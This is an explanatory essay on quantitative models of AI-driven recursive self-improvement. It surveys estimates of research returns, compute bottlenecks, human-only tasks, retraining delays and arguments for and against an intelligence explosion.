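In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the assumption in the bottom row. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and each improvement is harder to find than the last, so steady algorithmic progress requires steady growth in compute for experiments. If all compute grows half as fast, so do algorithmic efficiency and METR's time horizon. A time horizon that had doubled every 7 months would then double every 14 months.

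Whitfill and colleagues applied this model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend suggested, and an 80% success rate seven years later than on that trend. Time horizons have since grown faster than the old trend, so these dates are probably too late. The model also predicts that, with the same algorithms, time horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales. They checked this in two families of AI models and found a good fit, with some levelling off among the largest models.

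Compute is unlikely to stop growing. Even if the industry spent the same amount on chips every year, the total stock would still grow for years, and each year's chips would be better than the last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms alone would reduce the computing cost of a given task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if the most capable systems were improving much more slowly than before.

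All these calculations leave out research done by AI. Whitfill and colleagues exclude it deliberately because they assume that compute for experiments, not labour, limits the search for better algorithms. If large numbers of AI systems doing research could find improvements without many more experiments, algorithms might advance faster even while compute growth slowed.

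## How AI research feeds back into AI progress

Once AI does research, the supply of research labour grows as AI improves. Bostrom describes the process in *Superintelligence* with a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. While people do the research, optimization power grows only as fast as companies can hire researchers. Once AI does most of the research, each improvement also adds to the effort available for the next.

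Suppose AI does all the research, and optimization power doubles whenever intelligence does. If recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further point of intelligence, stays constant, the rate of improvement doubles too, so intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also doubles, growth is linear. Growth is faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

The ratio can't produce a forecast by itself, because there is no agreed scale for intelligence or recalcitrance. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the problem as one of returns on investment. The returns depend on how much extra thinking an AI gains by building a better AI, and how much further improvement that extra thinking produces. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. More recent work uses the history of AI research.

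### Once around the loop

Better AI adds to research labour because a developer can run more copies on the same chips, run each copy faster, or get better work out of each one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large this workforce could be. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (word-pieces) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more compute to run than today's systems, and that no compute is used to serve customers.

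The extra labour produces better software, such as more efficient training methods, better training data and cheaper ways to run a model. If one discovery halved the compute that each AI researcher needs, the same chips could run 40 million researchers, who would then look for the next discovery. Chan and colleagues expect that, with research fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

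Other technologies have similar loops. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. But people still do much of the design work, so a better tool speeds up only part of it. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software improvement speeds up a larger part of the research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures each link in the feedback loop between AI research and AI progress by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% more efficient algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms by 1.2%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, 0.6. Existing algorithms also affect the search directly, because they can make new ones easier or harder to find. If they made it easier, with an elasticity of 0.3, adding this effect would bring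 the total to 0.9. Progress accelerates only if the total is above 1, so in this example it would gradually slow down.

### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Most recent models state the condition for acceleration in terms of r, the returns to research effort. This is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far, doubles once. The simplest version needs two assumptions:

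- Efficiency equals cumulative effort to the power r, with both set to 1 at the start.
- AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the effort it supplies each month is proportional to its efficiency.

To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>. That is 1.41 at r = 2, 2 at r = 1 and 4 at r = 0.5. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much effort as the one before. But AI is now twice as efficient, so it supplies effort twice as fast, and

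time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2 = time for the last doubling × 2<sup>(1/r − 1)</sup>.

At r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and at r = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before. The table shows when efficiency reaches each level if the first doubling takes six months.

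| Software efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | month 6 | month 6 | month 6 |
| 4 times | month 18 | month 12 | month 10.2 |
| 8 times | month 42 | month 18 | month 13.2 |
| 16 times | month 90 | month 24 | month 15.4 |
| 1,024 times | month 6,138 | month 60 | month 19.8 |

A thousandfold gain takes less than 20 months at r = 2, five years at r = 1 and more than 500 years at r = 0.5. At r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more research effort than the last, but progress still speeds up because the supply of labour has grown by 100%.

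The formula assumes that doubling research labour doubles the pace of research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, assumes a smaller gain, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and need compute for experiments. In the paper's central case, doubling research labour raises the pace by a factor of only 2<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 23%. The exponent in the formula becomes 0.3 × (1/r − 1), so at r = 2 each doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last, instead of 0.71 times. Progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1, but much more slowly.

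Values of r from different papers are not always comparable. Ord uses r for the exponent p in the growth equation dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>. Forethought's central assumptions give r = 1.2 by the definition used here but 1.05 by Ord's. The threshold is 1 under both definitions.

### The infinite end point and the real limits

At r = 2, the doubling times in the example add up to 20.5 months, so the formula gives infinite efficiency before the end of month 21. This is a sign that the formula stops applying, not a prediction. The formula assumes that r never changes, but r must eventually fall, because no algorithm can do a top expert's work on a pocket calculator.

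Forethought models this by lowering r a little with each doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can achieve. Davidson and Houlden start from human learning to estimate how far away this limit is. A person's brain performs roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a lifetime of learning. They suppose that the first AI able to automate all AI research will take 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, in which case training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this factor at between 100 and one million.

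Human learning is probably well short of the limit too. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> connections but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about 10<sup>9</sup> pieces in 30 years, which is far too little by this standard. People also spend little of their lives studying AI research, and evolution had to build brains from slow cells that communicate over physical distances. Forethought guesses that better data and algorithms could add another factor of 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>.

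Together, these estimates imply that efficiency could improve by a factor of 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. The figures are largely guesswork. In the LessWrong comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

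An explosion could also end well before software reaches its limit. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. AI may also lack training data on skills that people have never put into words. An explosion that stopped at either of these limits would produce something less capable than the perfect reasoner that discussions of superintelligence sometimes assume.

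Ord's main objection to the standard models is that they treat improvement as continuous, when it comes in rounds. Suppose AI's ability starts at 1, and each three-month round multiplies it by twice its current level. The first round doubles ability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by 16 and the fourth by 256. The doubling time falls from three months to 1.5, then to 0.75 and 0.375, and would keep falling towards zero. Ability rises 32,768-fold in a year, but would stay finite however long growth continued. In a continuous model with the same link between ability and the rate of improvement, every small gain would speed up the research immediately, and ability would become infinite in about two months. Ord doubts that rounds can become arbitrarily short, and therefore considers growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite to be the more realistic result of a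 strong feedback loop.

Some measures could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between mistakes would be infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, but might still be worse than people at learning from experience or having original ideas.

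### Estimating r from past research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing growth in research inputs with growth in software efficiency. If the number of researchers doubles while efficiency doubles twice, r is 2. They conclude that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate after AI takes over the research.

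Much of the data behind this work comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* studies software research because it is arguably the closest available proxy for AI development. Forethought considers the image-recognition figures the best of this data. They show training efficiency doubling about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubles. Davidson and Houlden adjust this number for the differences between past image-recognition research and a future in which AI does all the work on a fixed stock of chips.

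| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main stage of training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't find new algorithms by moving to larger scales | 1.7 |
| Many of the easier improvements will be gone by about 2030 | 1.2 |

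Forethought's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a probability of about 60% that r is above 1. The adjustments matter more than the starting data. They first nearly triple the estimate and then divide it by more than three, and each is uncertain. The step from 1.4 to 2.8 relies on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. The step from 3 to 1.7 relies on the difference between two estimates of how fast image-recognition algorithms improved, one of which found a doubling every 9 months and the other every 16. Without that step, the central estimate would have been well above 2, and if the step had been twice as large on a logarithmic scale, the estimate would have been below 1.

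Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but only one of the three 90% ranges was entirely above 1. The widest ran from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers. Such a count can miss contributors from neighbouring fields if it is narrow, or include people who did not contribute if it is broad. Either way, r will be wrong if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who did the work. When Ho and Whitfill used data on AI companies and allowed for the compute that researchers need, their estimate was about a third as large, which put r below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*,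 found that their results on compute depended heavily on how they modelled experiments.

Chan and colleagues give further reasons why r could be higher or lower than estimated. Researchers and compute increased together in the past, so an estimate may credit researchers with progress that depended on larger training runs. In that case, r would be lower once compute stopped growing. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, and including these would raise r. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers train AI, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they run it. Nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns in both.

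Tadepalli doubts that any single number is enough. If extra copies were always as useful as smarter ones, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore estimates two kinds of returns. Efficiency returns measure how quickly research effort increases the amount of work AI can do with given chips. Capability returns measure how quickly it enables AI to do tasks that only people could do before. Both have to exceed 1 for an explosion, because more efficient AI is of limited use if people still have to do some essential tasks, and AI that can do more tasks has to spread the same compute over all of them.

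Tadepalli's best estimates are 1.07 for efficiency returns (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability returns (0.60 to 8.22). Both are above 1, but only 49% of simulations produce an explosion, because in the rest at least one of the two values is too low. Efficiency is usually the weaker one. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2 to 50 times a year, so present data can't show which of these cases is closer to reality.

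Most published estimates are close to 1, but their ranges extend well above and below it, so they don't support confidence about whether automated research will set off an explosion.

### One-off speed-ups and sustained acceleration

Automating research would speed up progress whatever the value of r, because it would greatly increase the supply of labour. The value of r determines how progress changes after this initial speed-up.

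Forethought imagines a company that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900, but in a simple economic model it makes software progress only about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers contributes a factor of about 2.8, and having each think 30 times as fast contributes another 5.5. In a survey, five AI researchers gave answers that implied a speed-up of 10 times when they estimated the total directly and 28 times when they considered each source of gains separately. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They keep their estimate low partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements.

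To see how such a speed-up combines with r, suppose that software efficiency has been doubling every six months and that automation makes progress eight times as fast. The next doubling then takes about three weeks. By the simple formula:

- At r = 0.5, the following doublings take 1.5, 3 and 6 months. Progress is back to its old pace after about five months and continues to slow. Efficiency has risen eightfold by then, which would otherwise have taken 18 months.
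- At r = 1, efficiency keeps doubling every three weeks or so, giving 16 doublings in a year.
- At r = 2, the doublings get shorter from the start, and the formula's infinite end point is less than three months away.

These cases would be hard to distinguish after only one month. Even the r = 1 case could be dangerous. Ord notes that if automation made everything happen ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year, without any change in the basic shape of the curve.

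Sustained acceleration could in principle begin before AI has automated all research, and full automation would not guarantee it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that, at present, acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reported speed-ups puts the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. By this estimate, the feedback loop is adding to progress but could not keep it accelerating without more people or compute. The gain per point has been rising, though, and the paper does not rule out that it could reach the 15% threshold soon.

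A high rate of progress is therefore weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the loop to the spread of a disease, using a reproduction number much like k in a nuclear reactor. If an improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next generation, the number is above 1 and gains build on one another. More chips or researchers can speed up progress while the number stays below 1, and progress can still look ordinary after the number passes 1 because the gains are small at first and each generation takes time to develop. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled could fit a number above or below 1.

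Burtsev also shows that a group of companies could have a self-sustaining loop even if none of its members did. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at one leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large at the same company and one 0.4 times as large at the other, which copies or learns from it. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but together they produce 1.1 units of new improvement for each earlier unit, which measuring the loop inside only one company would not detect.

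### How fast and how far

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly research might accelerate if AI did all of it. They use the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent doubling time for training efficiency. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

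This calculation depends on r and on how much additional research labour speeds up progress. In the averaged estimates, doubling labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord and Tadepalli both use models in which doubling labour can at most double the pace, and Forethought's central assumption is that it increases the pace by 23%. With Forethought's assumption, the same r and the same first doubling, a tenfold increase in pace would take about six years instead of 17 months. Software would also have to become nearly a trillion times as efficient, which might be beyond its limits.

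Chan and colleagues leave out the initial speed-up from automation, whereas Forethought includes it. Davidson and Houlden ran simulations with many combinations of initial speed-up, r, response to additional labour and distance to the limit. They found a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% for at least ten years of progress. The probabilities of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months were about 40% and 10%.

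A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain in AI from compute and software combined. Forethought assumes that each contributed half of that gain, so with compute fixed, three years of progress takes six years' worth of software improvements. As an illustration, Forethought considers six years of overall progress, equal to a million times as much effective compute. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might end with 30 million that think 120 times as fast as a person and are far more capable than any human researcher.

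In the central case, most of the speed comes from the initial boost. Forethought's median r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the limit, so it drops below 1 one-sixth of the way there. If the limit is 11 powers of ten away, that happens once training has become about 70 times as efficient. Until then the pace of progress rises by less than a third, and afterwards it declines. Compressing ten years of progress into one generally requires r to start much higher and the limits to be distant. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one is not achievable unless AI finds a fundamentally new approach, because efficiency would otherwise have to improve by about 30 powers of ten.

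The simulations start when AI has just automated all research, although by then it will have been speeding up research for years. When Forethought included this gradual build-up, the probability of compressing ten years of progress into one rose from about 18% to 32%. This version starts with less advanced software, which leaves more room for improvement and makes r higher.

All these models use a smooth trend to represent a process nobody has observed. Economists developed the equations for industries that grew by a few percent a year, and Chan and colleagues warn that they may not hold when research labour grows far faster. The models also measure AI mainly by its efficiency. Ord argues that they describe something closer to an explosion in the quantity of labour than in intelligence. The models may understate what is possible, since developers could also use the labour to make AI more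 intelligent.

Better measurements of r would help only up to a point. Ord shows that we can't infer from a period of accelerating returns that growth will keep accelerating, because returns may change later. Small differences in r near the threshold also lead to very different outcomes, since progress accelerates at r = 1.1 but fades at r = 0.9. Measurements of AI's abilities are rough, and no current estimate of r is precise enough to distinguish between these two values.

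Ord recommends that AI companies also report how long each round of improvement takes, especially for the main stages of training. In Burtsev's model, the length of a round limits the pace. If each improvement leads to another 1.5 times as large and a round takes six months, the extra gains can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many researchers the company has. To go faster, the company would have to shorten each round or increase the gain from it.

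## What could slow the feedback loop

AI that does research still needs chips for experiments, people for the tasks it can't do, and time to train each new model. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback loop, even if research effort brings high returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute for experiments and for training, because a company could have enough of one and too little of another.

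### Compute for experiments

Researchers test whether an idea improves AI by training and running models, which uses compute. Automation could multiply research labour within months, while the stock of chips grows much more slowly. Labour and compute are substitutes if more thinking can largely replace experiments, for example by choosing and designing them better. They are complements if most ideas need a test that uses a lot of compute, however carefully someone has thought about them.

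Suppose a company's research labour rises tenfold while its compute stays the same. Economists often combine two inputs with the Cobb-Douglas formula, which with equal weights is

research input = labour<sup>0.5</sup> × compute<sup>0.5</sup>.

Research input then rises by a factor of 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.2. If every researcher instead needs a fixed amount of compute to contribute, the extra labour adds nothing, because the new researchers have no chips to work with.

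The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case and 0 when the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. The table shows how much research input rises at different values of σ, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |
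| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.83 (mild complements) | 2.8 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no change | no change | no change |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is below 1, there is a limit to how much labour alone can speed up software progress, but that limit varies enormously with the exact value. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a value equivalent to 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That would rule out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but each day would still bring a month of progress at today's pace. At 0.5, the same researchers could do little more than double the pace.

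Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labour.

On this approach, σ is 2.58. When the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much compute per employee (2<sup>2.58</sup>), so compute and labor look like strong substitutes.

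Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As the leading models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn about them. The relevant input is then the number of near-full-scale experiments a company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute for its largest models. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though chips have become cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

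The two results have opposite implications for an explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model,

speed of algorithmic progress = constant × A<sup>φ</sup> × (research input)<sup>λ</sup>,

where A is the quality of existing algorithms, φ describes how they affect the search for new ones, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips depends on σ. The last column uses invented values of φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, with equal weights for labour and compute.

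| Labour and compute | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3, so an explosion |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | φ + λ × labour's weight > 1 | 0.9, so none |
| Complements (σ below 1) | φ > 1 | 0.5, so none |

Whitfill and Wu find the condition in the bottom row fairly implausible because, if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

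Neither estimate of σ is strong evidence. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu applied a reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024, one unit of research compute for every three of training compute, to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second result badly wrong. The first result uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ. Instead, doing so reversed the conclusion.

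The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can guide the design of large models. If a test at one-thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But this fixed advantage would not remove the limit in Whitfill and Wu's model, because the number of experiments could not keep growing. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

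Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But a University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. That fits the evidence that some algorithms show their full advantage only at scale. However, human researchers made those advances when compute was growing quickly and they had less reason to limit their use of it.

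Compute could also slow research without being a strong complement to labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives compute a weight of two-thirds, so ten times the labour with the same compute raises research input by a factor of only 2.2 (10<sup>1/3</sup>). This is why that study's estimate of r fell so far once it allowed for compute.

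### Tasks AI cannot yet do

If a research project takes people ten days, and AI can do the tasks that fill nine of them, the project still takes one day even when AI does its part instantly. Research therefore goes at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. Raising that limit requires AI to take over some of the remaining day's work.

When productivity rises sharply in some activities, the ones that improve slowly come to dominate the total cost. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is a common reason for doubting that partial automation could produce an explosion. Tadepalli works out how quickly AI would have to take over the remaining tasks to avoid this effect.

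In Tadepalli's model, two ceilings limit a company's research. One comes from the tasks that only people can do:

highest possible output = human labour ÷ (human-only share of tasks)<sup>1/(1 − s)</sup>,

where s measures how far more work on one task can make up for less work on another. If it can't at all, s is zero and the formula gives the tenfold limit in the example. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, which gives a limit of about 370 times when AI can do 90% of tasks, and about 130,000 times when it can do 99%.

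The other ceiling is the total supply of labour. If a company's chips can do 20 times as much work as its human staff, total output can't exceed 21 times what the staff would produce alone, even if AI can do nearly every task. Teaching AI to do more tasks doesn't raise this limit, because the company has to spread the same chips over more work. AI also has to become more efficient, so that the same chips supply more labour.

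Output always stays below the lower of these two ceilings. For progress to keep accelerating, both must rise fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the slower one determines the long-run pace. Tadepalli compares the growth of each with the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022:

- **AI labour from a given stock of chips.** Efficiency on a fixed set of tasks has improved about 2.5-fold a year. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.
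- **The human bottleneck.** METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human-only work. Each doubling of research effort then raises the human ceiling about 11-fold.

Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. If that is right, whether AI labour becomes cheap fast enough matters more than the usual worry about tasks left to humans. At the central estimates, reducing the returns on efficiency by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion.

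The estimate for the human bottleneck assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But real research may include short tasks that AI does badly. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If AI remained unable to do a few such tasks for years, the human-only share would shrink more slowly than time horizons suggest. The lengths of METR's tasks also make the estimate quite uncertain. Within Tadepalli's range, doubling the horizon could automate anywhere from 30% to 73% of the remaining work.

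The model leaves out compute for experiments, so Tadepalli's finding that 49% of simulations produce an explosion doesn't reflect that limit. The model also omits factors that could make an explosion more likely. It assumes people always keep some tasks, so it can't describe what happens once AI does everything. It also treats an AI with far better research taste than any person as only a more efficient worker, though such an AI might find approaches that people would have missed.

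### Time to train each new model

A better training method makes AI researchers more capable only after the company has trained a model with it. Chan and colleagues report that leading training runs can take three months or more. Ord shows that a minimum time per round of improvement rules out infinite growth, but for forecasting it is more useful to know how much retraining would slow an explosion.

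Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts with a simple calculation in which retraining makes acceleration take roughly 20% longer. Suppose software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A developer can achieve this with one more doubling of efficiency, by training an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time. The pace of progress then doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five.

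Retraining would greatly slow the acceleration in the most extreme scenarios but have little effect on gradual ones. For example, if one doubling of efficiency would otherwise have been enough to double the pace of progress, a company that has to retrain would need two. The calculation also assumes that the company can shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips. If it can't, the delay could be much longer.

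Forethought also simulated an explosion that begins as soon as AI has automated all AI research. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach its infinite end point, though in reality some other limit would stop progress before then.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With a first training run of 100 days | With a first training run of 30 days |
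|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

With a 100-day run, the explosion takes more than three times as long as it would without retraining, a far bigger delay than 20%. The simulation assumes that training still takes as long as it does today, even though software is already improving ten times as fast. The simple calculation assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs all along. Retraining would therefore slow the explosion more if automation came suddenly than if it came gradually.

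Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if the first training run takes about three months, but much more plausible if developers have already cut runs to a month or less. Developers could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, by giving it better tools or instructions, running it more efficiently or training it further. Nobody knows how far such improvements could go. Davidson and Houlden included retraining in one version of their later simulations, and Forethought reports that the main conclusions still held.

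The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its model until August 2026. In earlier versions, better software improved the AI researchers immediately. The new version simulates the leading company's training run, so a discovery has its full effect only after the company trains a model that uses it. The change made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast one.

The group acknowledges that it may have missed other delays of the same kind. Such delays are easy to overlook because they hold up research only once everything around them has become fast. To allow for missed delays, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, adjusted the model's results to give a 25% probability that takeoff from an Automated Coder to TED-AI lasts at least six months.

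### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that current evidence points away from an intelligence explosion. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman in some narrow fields, and he expects progress to remain extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

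Naam's case depends on how much effort steady progress already takes. AI companies have kept up their pace by using exponentially more resources, and ideas get harder to find as the easier ones run out. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress from slowing. Suppose a company has to double its research effort every year to maintain the same pace. If AI doubled its staff's productivity in a year, its engineers could truthfully report a huge benefit while outsiders saw no acceleration.

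He also argues that AI contributes far less to actual progress than impressive figures suggest. An AI can do well on benchmarks and still struggle with real research, which is harder and less tidy. In a follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that huge numbers of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. If he is right, the size of an automated workforce, even in the millions, is a poor guide to how fast it could make discoveries.

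Coding assistants have made much of AI research easier. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) likewise expected them to help bring a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff.

The size of Naam's gap is open to dispute. He uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but by that paper's own rough figures, the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong to reach the threshold (a 15% gain per index point instead of 9%). Chan and colleagues believe newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Naam himself stresses that better data is needed and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

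One of Naam's arguments has also weakened since he wrote. In September he saw no signs of runaway acceleration, but in November METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. But progress can still speed up even if the loop can't sustain itself. The harder problem for Naam is that the loop should strengthen as AI takes over more tasks, so one that is too weak now could become strong enough later. His case is therefore a better reason to doubt an explosion soon than to rule one out after full automation.

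Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the dispute may be the wrong focus for discussions of AI safety. Smith, who published Naam's posts, thinks AI is improving so quickly that it will probably become strongly superhuman in most fields even without an explosion.

### Patel's answers to objections

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he replies to readers who disagreed, including one who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes.

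Patel largely accepts this reader's observation. Current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace a video editor. Patel's argument requires AI to be good at only one job, AI research. Automated researchers could then make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting systems would be good at many other jobs. If so, AI could go from being bad at most jobs to being good at nearly all of them in a short time, so its poor performance in an ordinary office is weak evidence against an explosion.

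Another critic, Cindy Wu, objects that AI can improve only against a measure someone has defined. She argues that most of the work is turning a vague goal, such as general intelligence, into a score that AI can't cheat. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures. During pre-training, for example, developers can check how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. They could also measure how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

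Patel adds that better learning methods tend to be useful far beyond the problem that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works well for generating text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the same methods now help in many other fields. Automated researchers might therefore make AI more capable in general by working on problems with clear answers, even if nobody can define general intelligence precisely.

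This is a strong reply to the claim that AI research has no clear measure of success. It is less helpful against the limit on compute, because each of these measures requires a trained model, and an automated researcher may have to wait for the chips to train one. To run the general relativity test, a company would have to train an AI on old texts alone, and it would have to repeat that training a hundred times to compare a hundred learning methods.

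Wu also doubts that AI could simply automate the production of training data. On this point, Patel cites his experiment with Jerry Han, in which newer data helped more than newer methods. Public datasets improved mainly because researchers filtered them better and generated better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in law or medicine, so AI that could do their work could also improve the data.

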